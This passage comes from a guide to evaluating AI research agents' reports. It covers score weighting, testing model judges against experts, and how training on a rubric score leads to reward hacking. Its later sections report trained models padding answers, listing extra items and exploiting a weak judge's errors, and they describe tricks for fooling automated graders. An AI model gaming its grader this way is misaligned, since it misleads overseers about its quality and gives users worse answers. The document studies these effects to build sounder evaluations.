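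### Reporting the parts without a total

The last option is to publish the separate results and leave out the total. Yu and colleagues report how often each agent got the right result separately from whether it followed the process. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both got the right result in 77.5% of runs, but GLM also followed the process in 21.7% of all runs, compared with 13.3% for DeepSeek. DeepResearch Bench similarly reports its quality score separately from its citation results.

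A profile of separate scores suits a reader who has one decision to make and time to look at several figures. It is less useful for a team that tests its agent after every change and needs an automatic verdict. Readers may also rely on whichever score they understand best, often the word count. If the evaluator must publish a total, the separate scores should appear beside it so that readers can see the differences lost in the total.

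### When part of the grader fails

Calls to a model judge sometimes time out or return an answer that the grading code can't read. The evaluator has to decide in advance how to handle these failures, because every automatic substitute for the missing judgement changes the score for reasons unrelated to the report.

Suppose the coded checks count for 60% of the grade and the judge's score for Report A is missing. The checks gave A full marks, and the judge would have given it 0.6.

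| Treatment of the missing judge score | Report A's total |
|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | 0.60 |
| Use a neutral 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Leave it out and use only the surface score | 1.00 |
| The score if the call had worked | 0.84 |

The neutral value happens to come close here, but it would raise the score of a terrible report and lower that of an excellent one. Leaving out the judge is worse, since it gives A a perfect score. It is better to retry the call and, if that fails, mark the report as ungraded. The evaluator should publish the number of ungraded reports, because otherwise an agent whose difficult reports tend to crash the judge will look better than it is.

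Other faults exist before the grader scores any reports. Li and colleagues use software to check that the weights add up to one and that no safety rule forbids an action the task requires. A report grader can contain similar contradictions, such as requiring an agent to state 20 key facts and cite a source for each in under 150 words.

### The two briefings under each rule

The evaluator computes the surface score by averaging three checks. The citation score is the number of citations divided by eight, capped at 1.

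| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Keyword coverage | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Citation count | 1.00 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| Average surface score | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Judge's score | 0.60 | 0.80 |

With 60% of the weight on the surface score and 40% on the judge, the totals are:

Report A: 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.84

Report B: 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.82

Report A wins. With equal weights it scores 0.80 and Report B scores 0.82, so B wins. To find where the order changes, the evaluator can compare the two leads. A is ahead by 0.17 on the surface score, and B is ahead by 0.20 with the judge. A therefore wins if:

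w × 0.17 > (1 − w) × 0.20

This is true when w is above about 0.54. Nobody at the council could say why 55% is a better weight than 50%, but the choice determines which briefing wins.

The other rules also disagree.

| Rule | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| At least eight citations, then the judge's score | 0.60 | Fails |
| At least 80% citation precision, then the judge's score | Fails | 0.80 |
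| Meets the requested length and number of sources, and scores at least 0.70 with the judge | Fails | Fails |
| Goes to a person if the surface and judge scores differ by more than 0.30 | Goes to a person | Does not |

The two citation gates give opposite results because B has fewer citations, but all of them support the claims they are attached to. The precision gate is the better choice for the council because it tests whether readers can rely on the citations.

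Changing what the grader measures can matter more than changing the weights. In the next table, the 60/40 split stays fixed and one part of the calculation changes at a time.

| Change | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Score length as pass or fail | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Give no half marks on the judge's rubric | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Leave out keyword coverage | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Use key facts and citation precision instead of keywords and citation count | 0.62 | 0.88 |

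In the last row, B leads on both the average of the checks and the judge's score, so it wins whatever the weights are. This version takes more work, because a model or a person has to match the facts and read the cited pages, but the evaluator no longer has to justify choosing between weights of 50% and 60%.

### Should Report B lose marks for breaking instructions?

Report B is 100 words below the accepted range and has seven sources when the officer asked for at least eight. That minimum is unambiguous, and an agent that ignores it may ignore a more important instruction next time. The officer may also have a reason for it that the evaluator doesn't know about, such as a council rule on evidence. B should therefore lose some marks on instruction-following.

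The three missing terms are different because the officer never asked for them and the agent never saw the list. B gives the key fact on all three subjects, so it loses keyword marks only for its wording. Without the keyword check, B wins at 60/40 even after losing marks for its length and its missing source. Those two shortfalls would put A ahead only if the surface score carried at least about 66% of the weight.

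How much to deduct depends on what the instruction is for. If a council rule says that officers can't circulate a briefing with fewer than eight sources, B has to fail until someone fixes it. If the officer chose eight as a rough guide to good evidence, rejecting B in favor of A would defeat the purpose of the instruction.

B's shortfalls are also much easier to fix. B has 12 true claims without a supporting citation, and the agent could add a source for one of them. It could use the extra 100 words to explain who can apply for an exemption. Report A would need new citations, corrections to 12 false claims and a different recommendation.

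## Testing the grader before relying on its scores

A grader that uses key facts and citation precision scores Report B higher however the two measures are weighted. That is probably right, but the two briefings are very different, so one correct choice is weak evidence that the grader will get the next one right. Before the council relies on the grader, someone has to test it, usually by comparing its results with those of people who know the subject. Researchers call this kind of testing meta-evaluation.

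### Comparing the grader with people

1. Collect reports of varied quality, from several agents and on several tasks.
2. Have at least two qualified people score each report on the grader's criteria, without seeing its scores.
3. Compare the people with each other, then the grader with the people.
4. Read the reports on which they disagree, and decide whether the grader, the person or the criterion is at fault.
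5. Fix the grader and test it on reports that nobody used to fix it.
6. Repeat the test after any change to the judge model, its instructions or the kind of report it grades.

The third step gives the evaluator a standard for judging the grader. If two experts agree on 60% of reports, a grader that agrees with each of them on 60% does about as well as a third expert would.

In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) adjusted their judge's instructions until its scores for 120 reports were close to the average of three experts' scores. For their main test, they measured the remaining difference on the same 120 reports. For quality, it was 0.72 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and it would probably be larger on new reports.

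Reading the disagreements can reveal faults that statistics would not explain. Anthropic describes tasks in a METR benchmark where agents were told to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction failed and did worse than models that ignored it. Anthropic also suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that the evaluator doesn't mistake its guesses for verdicts.

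### Percentage agreement and rank correlation

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which the grader and a person reach the same verdict, such as which of two reports is better. Rank correlation compares two orderings. When there are no ties, Kendall's τ is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose three agents each write three reports, one per task, and an expert and a grader score all nine reports out of 10. Each cell of this invented example shows the expert's score, then the grader's.

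| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9, 7 | 6, 9 | 8, 8 | 7.7, 8.0 |
| Q | 6, 8 | 7, 5 | 5, 7 | 6.0, 6.7 |
| R | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 6, 4 | 4.7, 4.7 |

By average score, the expert and the grader both rank P first, Q second and R third. All three pairs of agents are in the same order, so τ is (3 − 0)/3, or 1.

The grader does much worse on individual reports. Each task has three pairs of reports to compare. The grader and the expert rank the same report higher in two pairs on Task 1, one on Task 2 and two on Task 3, so they agree on 5 of 9 pairs, or 56%. The τ values for the three tasks are 0.33, −0.33 and 0.33, which average 0.11.

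The grader still ranks the agents correctly because its errors largely cancel out. It scores R one point too high on two tasks and two points too low on the third, so R's average is correct. Averaging can't remove errors that are all in the same direction, such as a bias toward one agent's style.

A high rank correlation also doesn't show that the scores are right. If a grader scores every report two points higher than the expert does, τ is 1, but with a pass mark of 6 the grader will pass reports the expert scored 4. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) makes the same distinction. It found a median correlation of 0.69 between judges and experts across 13 studies, which shows that the judges ranked the work fairly well but not that they would pass the right items.

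### The Allen Institute's study of ScholarQA-CS2

In March 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, found a similar gap with real reports. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested the institute's own benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, which has 100 test questions and 100 development questions about computer science, all from real users. The final score is the average of four measures scored by a model judge.

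| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Answer recall | Share of the rubric's necessary points that the report covers |
| Answer relevance | Share of paragraphs that directly address the question |
| Citation precision | Share of citations that fully or partly support their claims |
| Citation recall | Share of claims that their citations fully support |

Five experts with advanced degrees ranked sets of three reports, drawn from six systems, by awarding gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. The 200 sets produced 600 pairwise judgements. Two experts ranked every set, and each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes. That adds up to at least 300 hours of work, or about $9,300 at the average rate of $31 an hour.

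The grader rarely gives two reports exactly the same score, so Hwang and colleagues counted close scores as ties. They chose the cutoff so that the grader produced ties about as often as the experts did. The second column covers only the comparisons on which the experts agreed.

| | All comparisons | Experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' agreement with each other | 55.0% | 100% |
| Grader's agreement with experts | 51.6% | 62.4% |
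| τ across systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| τ across systems, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| τ across individual reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Each comparison had three possible outcomes, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The grader agreed with the experts almost as often as they agreed with each other. That is respectable, but the council couldn't rely on the grader to choose between two particular briefings.

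Much of the disagreement about how the systems rank involved the research assistant Elicit, which the experts placed fifth of six and the grader placed second. In the published rankings, the experts and the grader agreed on the order of 11 of the 15 pairs of systems, and three of the four reversals involved Elicit. These rankings give a τ of (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47, which rises to 0.80 without Elicit. The reported figures are slightly lower, possibly because the study averaged results from its two sets of questions.

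Elicit may not be solely responsible for the problem, because the researchers put every report into the same format to hide which system wrote it, and they acknowledge that this may have hurt Elicit's reports. Excluding Elicit helps to locate the problem, but 0.70 is not a fair estimate of how well the grader would rank a new product. Readers could not have predicted the dispute from the leaderboard. Ai2's *AstaBench* (2025), which introduced the larger suite that includes this benchmark, listed Elicit among the three best tools for scientific questions, all of which scored about 85% or higher.

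Changing the judge model did little. With six alternative judges and settings, agreement with the experts ranged from 51.5% to 57.1%.

### Asking experts the grader's own questions

An expert's favorite report may not have the most relevant paragraphs or the best citations, so Hwang and colleagues tested the four metrics separately by asking experts to judge reports on each one. This raised the time needed to judge three reports to 90 minutes. Near-experts judged reports on 20 questions close to their own field. Deep experts judged reports on 25 questions that they had written themselves, usually about their own research.

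The table shows how often each of the grader's metrics agreed with the experts' overall preference and with their judgement of the same quality.

| Grader's metric | Near-experts: preference | Near-experts: same quality | Deep experts: preference | Deep experts: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
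| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

Agreement on answer recall more than doubled when the experts judged coverage instead of picking a favorite. An evaluator with only the experts' preferences might have discarded a metric that works moderately well.

Citation precision did not benefit, partly because the experts chose which five to eight claims to check and the judge often chose others. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had also checked. They agreed with the judge on 69% of verdicts about whether a claim was fully supported and 75% of verdicts about whether a citation supported its claim. Without Elicit's reports, these figures were 75% and 81%. Matching the claims probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because giving a yes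 or no verdict on one claim is also easier than comparing two reports.

In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers rejected. The council should therefore expect this sort of grader to score citations too high.

Agreement on the average score was lower when the raters had deeper expertise, at 58.7% compared with 66.7%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. This is plausible, but the two sets of raters also differed in the questions and one of the systems they judged. The higher figure comes from 60 pairs and the lower from 75, so chance alone could explain the difference. Agreement on answer relevance was higher with deeper expertise.

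When near-experts and deep experts took a second look at 151 disagreements with the judge about relevance, both groups stood by their own answer about 15–17% of the time. Near-experts more often accepted the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the disagreement subjective. Near-experts may be the better comparison for judging whether ordinary councillors would find a briefing useful, but the council needs a specialist to catch a subtle mistake about the electricity network.

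### Why other benchmarks report higher agreement

Hwang and colleagues list the agreement figures that other benchmarks reported.

| Benchmark | Systems compared | Experts with each other | Grader with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |

The treatment of ties explains part of the gap. If one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner, ScholarQA-CS2 counts a full disagreement. Hwang and colleagues say that half credit for these cases would raise the experts' agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. But half credit could raise it to at most 77.5%, even if every disagreement involved a tie. Full credit could produce 82.9%, which would mean the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

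The choice of systems matters even more. Hwang and colleagues recalculated agreement for smaller groups of their six systems.

| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Grader with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| One good, one middling, one poor | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Best three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |

The same grader agrees with experts 84% or 43% of the time, depending on which reports it compares. An evaluator should therefore test the grader on the kind of comparison it will make, which for most teams is between two good agents or two versions of the same agent.

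Published agreement figures don't all measure the same thing. Fan and colleagues' grader ranked three reports in exactly the same order as the experts in 61.1% of cases. This is a harder test than choosing the better of two reports, because guessing would succeed one time in six instead of one in two.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher correlations. Three experts rated 72 reports by six agents for breadth, depth and overall quality. Within each task, τ between the grader and the experts' average rating was 0.70 to 0.75, compared with 0.25 for individual reports in the Ai2 study. Some of the difference may arise because averaging three people's ratings removes some individual quirks, and because the grader was built to measure breadth and depth. Huang and colleagues compared several versions of their formula on the same 72 reports, so the result for the final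 version may slightly overstate the agreement.

How well a grader agrees with humans can depend as much on which humans are chosen as on the grader. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had one judge score 1,600 news summaries. Its scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, depending on which quality was being rated, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well with each other, and the experts' scores predicted theirs no better than the judge's did. Raters can therefore be consistent with each other while measuring something other than what the evaluator wants. Expertise may not be the only reason the two groups differed, because the experts saw one another's scores before a second round and the crowdworkers did not.

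Recent judges often do about as well as an individual expert. On 72 research ideas, *InsightPro* (2026) found a correlation of 0.57 between experts and 0.59 between the experts and GPT-6 Astra, though the model did worse on soundness. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts comparing AI-written research reports agreed 58% of the time, and the judge matched the majority on 8 of 10 pairs. But *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) warns that even when a judge matches people overall, the items that are hard for it to rate can differ from those that are hard for people. An evaluator who sends people only the cases that are hard for the judge may miss some that people would find hard.

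### Tests that need few experts

An evaluator can find many faults without a panel by changing a report in a known way and checking that the score responds correctly.

| Test | Expected result | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Grade a reference report that an expert has confirmed is good | It passes every check | A check is broken, or requires something the task never mentioned |
| Grade an empty file | It fails, with no points for content | A formula gives points for nothing, or treats missing scores as average |
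| Grade an off-topic report with the right length and enough citations | It fails | Surface checks count for too much, or the judge ignores the request |
| Delete the passage that states a key fact | Coverage falls, and unrelated scores barely change | The judge rewards a mention of the topic, or an overall impression |
| Add repetition or empty sentences | Quality scores do not rise | The grader rewards length |
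| Swap the citations of two claims | Citation precision and recall fall, but the citation count stays the same | The grader isn't comparing each claim with its own source |
| Insert a false figure | Factual accuracy falls | The grader doesn't check facts, or checked only other claims |
| Grade the same report several times | The score hardly changes | Small differences between agents may be noise |

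Report B is a convenient test case. Deleting the passage on the installer shortage should lower its key-fact coverage from 9/10 to 8/10. Swapping the sources of two claims should lower citation precision from 7/7 to 5/7, if neither source supports the other claim. Changing the network's capacity from 300 heat pumps to 3,000 should lower factual accuracy from 19/20 to 18/20 and key-fact coverage by one fact.

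The evaluator should look at the separate scores, because a total can hide a failure. Adding 400 words of repetition to Report B raises its length score from 0.92 to 1.00, as it should, so a slightly higher total is not evidence about the judge. An off-topic report can also score surprisingly well. A 1,500-word essay on Roman underfloor heating with eight real sources gets full marks for length and citation count and none for keywords, so its surface score is 0.67. That score has 60% of the weight, so the essay's total is 0.40 even if the judge gives it zero.

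Code can make some of the changes. *BabelJudge* (2026) shuffles an answer's sentences, cuts sentences from the end, alters numbers, removes names or repeats text. These changes work in many languages because the code only has to recognize sentences, digits and capital letters.

More realistic errors need a model to write them and a person to check them. When *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) inserted mistakes into scientific papers, a manual check of 40 found that only 33 were definitely errors. Five were ambiguous and two were not errors, so a grader would have been right to ignore those two.

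*Time to REFLECT* (2026) used this approach on research agents, with two people checking every change. Models scored 200 original reports and versions with one planted fault, and succeeded when they gave the original a strictly higher score. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded 47.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 35.0%. These results show that an overall score can easily miss a single serious mistake. Success rates below 50% don't mean the models did worse than guessing, because a tie counted as a failure and a small fault may not change a coarse score. Checking one passage at a time worked better.

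Judges can also react to changes that should make no difference. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues at RAND, 2026) tested four judges on four benchmarks by reversing answers, rewording them, changing their length or layout and grading them repeatedly. No judge was reliable on every benchmark. Three benchmarks included tests that changed only the layout, such as the number of blank lines, and on two of those benchmarks the judges' average scores were lowest on these tests. Most tests used only ten samples, so the judges' exact rankings mean little. An evaluator can easily repeat the layout test, and a change in score would suggest that the judge is responding to appearance.

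Grading each of a few reports ten times will show how much scores usually vary between runs. The average score can also shift. In *RubricAtlas*, where deletions usually lowered scores and padding had no detectable effect, one judge scored 30 unchanged reports 2.5 points lower on average the second time. Without regrading unchanged reports, *RubricAtlas* might have wrongly attributed a drop in the padded reports' scores to the padding.

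### Can judges verify rubric criteria?

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) tested judges on a narrower task, deciding whether a report meets one stated criterion. The researchers collected 2,458 cases, 1,615 about research reports and 843 about the transcripts of coding agents. Two groups of people labeled every case and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers then settled the disagreements by rechecking the evidence. The whole process took about 500 hours.

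They scored 18 models on balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (accuracy on criteria that were met + accuracy on criteria that were not met) ÷ 2

Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading because the agents had met 83% of the criteria in the coding cases. A judge that always answered "met" would be right 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

| | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
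|---|---|---|
| Best judge | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Average of the two human groups | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.4 on research reports, by type | 95.1% on format, 86.4% on logic | |

The best judges were about as accurate as people, but an error rate near 5% still means one or two wrong verdicts on a rubric with 26 criteria. This accuracy is compatible with the much lower agreement in the Ai2 study. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous or a matter of taste, and did not ask whether a criterion was worth having. A judge can assess every criterion correctly and still score the worse report higher because the rubric leaves something out or gives it too little weight.

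The judges mainly made mistakes by accepting reports that met only part of a criterion or by adding requirements that the criterion did not contain, such as particular wording. On research reports, the mistakes of three of the best models overlapped by only 16.1% on average. A second judge from another company could therefore flag many of the first judge's errors for a person to check.

Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict helped less. Most of the gain came within three to five votes, and it was modest for research reports, since voting can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Checking several criteria in one call saved money and raised or lowered accuracy only slightly on research reports. On the coding transcripts, which were about seven times as long, every model did worse with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points.

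### How many reports to check by hand

Hand-checking a few reports leaves a lot of uncertainty about how often the grader is right. For a random sample, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of verdicts on which the grader and the person agree, and n is the number of reports. The table assumes 80% agreement and 30 minutes per report, the time experts took in the Ai2 study when they judged each metric.

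| Reports checked | Margin of error | Hours for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | 12.5 |
| 62 | ±10 points | 31 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 50 |
| 246 | ±5 points | 123 |

Halving the margin takes about four times as many reports, so it is worth deciding first how precise the answer has to be.

1. Choose the lowest agreement that would be acceptable. Suppose the council wants the grader's pass/fail verdict to match the energy adviser's at least 70% of the time.
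2. Use about 20 reports to find and fix obvious faults, and leave them out of the final figure.
3. Estimate the agreement from those reports and use the formula to choose a sample size. If it is about 80%, a margin of 10 points requires 62 new reports.
4. Draw those reports at random from different tasks. Ten reports on one question tell the evaluator less than ten on different questions, because the grader may make the same mistake on all of them.
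5. Calculate the result. If the verdicts match on 50 of the 62 reports, agreement is 81%, with a margin of about 10 points. The plausible range is 71% to 90%, which just clears the council's minimum.
6. Have a second person score some of the same reports, to find out how much of the remaining disagreement is a matter of opinion.

The formula is unreliable when agreement is close to 100%. If the grader matches the adviser on all 20 reports, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 15% (3 ÷ 20).

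The adviser's scores remain useful after the first test. When someone changes the judge's instructions, the evaluator can regrade the same 62 reports, paying only for the model calls. But if people keep adjusting the grader until it does well on those 62, they need a new sample to find out whether it has improved on other reports.

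## What happens when agents are trained or selected on the score

When a grader agrees with an expert on 81% of a sample of reports, that figure applies to reports like those in the sample. Training an agent to score well on that grader changes its reports in whatever way raises the score, so the figure may no longer apply.

If the council's evaluator trained both agents on the surface score, the agent that wrote Report B could gain by adding 100 words, three missing terms and one citation of any quality, which would make its report more like Report A. The agent that wrote Report A already has full marks, so the training would not push it to correct its 12 false claims.

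This is an example of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." When writers ignore the citation count, reports with more citations may be better researched, but an agent rewarded for the count can add citations without doing the research.

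### Deliberate gaming and unintended selection

A developer who has seen the grader's code can deliberately game it by telling the agent to include all ten terms, but gaming can also happen without anyone intending it.

Suppose an agent writes 20 briefings and the council picks the one with the highest score. Each score is partly quality and partly grader error, and the winner has probably been lucky with the error. If the two are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero:

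expected quality = average + (score − average) × Vq ÷ (Vq + Ve)

If the variance in true quality equals the variance in the scoring errors, picking a briefing that scores 20 points above average is still an improvement, but on average that briefing is only 10 points better than average. The result is worse if the errors follow a pattern. For example, if longer briefings get higher scores than they deserve, the council will tend to pick the longest ones.

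Training repeats this selection thousands of times. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same request, a grader scores them, and the training software makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. If an answer scored well because it listed extra terms, the model learns to list extra terms, even without any intention to cheat.

Researchers call this reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) defines it narrowly as cases where raising an imperfect score lowers the quality it is meant to measure. Evaluators should also worry about scores that rise while quality stays the same.

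### Essays written to fool e-rater

For *Stumping e-rater* (Powers and colleagues, 2001), ETS invited writing experts and others to write essays that its own automated grader, e-rater, would score higher or lower than they deserved. The essays answered questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, and trained readers also scored them. The writers were better at getting scores that were too high than too low. One wrote several paragraphs and repeated them 37 times, and e-rater gave the essay the top score of 6. Powers and colleagues warned against using e-rater as the only grader in a high-stakes test.

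In 2014 Perelman, the critic of word counts, worked with a group of students from MIT and Harvard to automate the attack. Their program, BABEL, takes up to three keywords and produces a grammatical but meaningless essay full of long words. One of its essays, about privacy, scored 5.4 out of 6 on MY Access!, a commercial grader. BABEL essays also got high scores from e-rater.

ETS pointed out that a person also scores each GRE essay. In 2018 its researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor described a filter that detects BABEL essays. Perelman replied in 2020 that the filter addressed a problem that did not exist, because nobody can run BABEL in an exam room. He saw the real problem as test-preparation companies that teach students to exploit the same weaknesses BABEL does.

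AI agents can generate any text while working on a task, so Perelman's point about the exam room doesn't apply to them. A filter for one kind of nonsense may also miss the next kind, especially if training rewards the agent for getting past the filter.

### The gaming test in Matter to Mechanism

A score made of several parts can be harder to game. *Matter to Mechanism* (Sourav, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which AI systems propose solutions to materials-science problems, such as a battery that loses capacity. Code grades each proposal with a weighted sum of six component scores. It can grade proposals for all 2,645 problems in under 90 seconds, while using a model judge would cost an estimated $150 to $400.

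To test the grader, the researchers created 75 altered outputs in each of three styles. The table shows the average change in three components and in the overall score, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Style of attack | Fit with the problem | Specific mechanism | Plausibility | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding technical jargon | +0.068 | −0.131 | −0.158 | −0.035 |
| Repeating the problem's own words | +0.133 | −0.130 | −0.089 | −0.035 |
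| Adding long, empty reasoning | +0.060 | −0.149 | −0.131 | −0.054 |

All three attacks raised the score for fit with the problem but lowered the overall score, because the same text did badly on other components. For example, repeating the problem's words added 0.027 to the total through fit, which has a weight of 0.20, but subtracted 0.023 through mechanism and 0.013 through plausibility. The other three components together must have subtracted about another 0.025.

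The attack results are encouraging, but none of the attacks was optimized against the overall score. The mechanism component checks for technical terms from a fixed list, numbers with units, and the names of laboratory techniques. An agent trained on the overall score could learn to put some of each into every answer.

The outputs also scored relatively high before they were altered. The mechanism score fell by as much as 0.149, so the originals must have averaged at least that much, while five of the six AI systems in the benchmark averaged only about 0.04. The test therefore doesn't show whether the same tricks could raise the score of a system as weak as those five.

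Using several components makes a score harder to game only if the easy ways of raising one component lower another. The council's three surface checks don't conflict in this way, because one padded paragraph can add words, expected terms and citations at once. Adding a check for irrelevant text would penalize that paragraph.

### Training agents on rubrics

Developers can also train on a judge's rubric score, which is harder to raise with empty text. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) uses this method for questions without a simple answer key. In one version, a model judge marks each criterion separately, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward. In another, the judge considers all the criteria together and gives one score.

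A fixed rubric can't anticipate every trick an agent will find. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, therefore trained a research agent on rubrics that change during training:

1. A model searches the web for each request and writes an initial rubric, which stays in use throughout.
2. The agent researches the request several times and writes a report each time.
3. Another model compares the reports and adds criteria that reward useful new findings or penalize bad habits.
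4. The software removes added criteria on which every report scored the same, and keeps the ones that best separate the reports.

One problem was that agents copied text word for word from sources. This raises citation precision, because a source always supports text copied from it, but it doesn't help the reader understand the evidence. Adding a criterion that penalizes copying can remove the reward for it.

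Training raised the agent's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Without the changing criteria, performance was up to two points lower, so the criteria account for only a small part of the gain. The final training run took 27,000 GPU hours.

A smaller experiment shows why testing on one benchmark isn't enough. Shao and colleagues trained an early version for 500 steps on fixed rubrics that a model had written without searching. Its score on ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark that Ai2 later compared with expert judgements, rose from 73.4 to 83.2, but its scores on the other three benchmarks fell by about two to three points each.

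### When scores rise and answers get worse

Three 2026 studies trained small models on rubrics and then graded them with a measure not used in training: *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues), and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues). The table shows their results for medical questions.

| Study | Measure close to the training score | Separate measure |
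|---|---|---|
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 | Score on criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | The training judge's score rose to 72% | A stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%, then averaged 28.2% late in training |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts | Judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4% |

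In the first study, the model's answers were four times as long after training as before. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. One criterion was not to bury the advice to seek care in a long answer.

A weighted sum encourages this, since a reminder to drink water may earn as much as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care. To measure the incentive, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice had no clear effect, since it lowered the reward by 0.9 points and rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved it by about one point.

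Shortening the answers by 42% did not solve the problem, since the score on the doctors' criteria stayed about the same.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the rubrics themselves. About 90% of the weight went to including something, and only 9% to being correct or leaving something out. After training, judges without the rubric rated the answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The answers contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

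These results came from a fairly accurate training judge. With a weaker one, the model also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When the model began to earn credit for a criterion, three stronger judges unanimously rejected that credit 39% of the time early in training and 65% of the time by the end. The weaker judge's typical mistakes included giving full credit to answers that met only half of a criterion or merely mentioned the right topic.

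Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model almost every time on creative and other writing tasks, but they disagreed about science.

Few published studies measure these effects in research reports. The three studies tested answers to questions rather than long reports with sources, and relied on model judges, although doctors wrote some of the criteria. Hardly any work tracks the length, citation counts and human-rated quality of reports together during training. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) notes that the number of effective citations depends on length and should appear beside it, but gives neither figure for its own agent. It is therefore unclear how quickly an agent trained on a report rubric would start padding its reports, or how much human readers would object.

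### Learning rubrics from human preferences

Another approach is to base the rubric on what people prefer. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare 5,651 pairs of reports, with at least three judging each pair. They then trained a model to write rubrics that would give the preferred report the higher score.

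The experts were told that longer reports and reports with more citations are not automatically better. They were to penalize padding and check whether citations were relevant and supported the claims. Without such warnings, experts who preferred longer reports could build that preference into the rubrics, and any agent trained on the rubrics could learn it.

The warnings may not have been enough, because the researchers encouraged the experts to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, which is too little time to read two long reports and check many of their sources. Even at that pace, judging every pair three times would take about 2,800 to 4,200 hours.

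On new pairs, the best rubric writer picked the preferred report 65.7% of the time. A fixed general rubric picked it 48.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and the experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time. When Lv and colleagues trained a research agent with the learned rubrics, its RACE score rose from 41.8 to 49.3, compared with 43.4 for rubrics written by GPT-5. But RACE uses a model judge, so the higher score doesn't show that the experts would have preferred the new reports.

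The learned rubrics still mostly give points for including content. Penalties make up 22% of the items but only about 12% of the total weight.

### Countermeasures and their costs

| Countermeasure | What it makes harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hide or rotate criteria | Learning one trick that always pays | Developers get less information about why an agent failed |
| Penalize irrelevant text | Padding and lists of loosely related points | Judges may penalize useful context |
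| Reward only verified citations | Adding weak or invented sources | The grader has to open and read pages |
| Have people grade new reports | Exploiting a model judge's blind spots | Experts' time |
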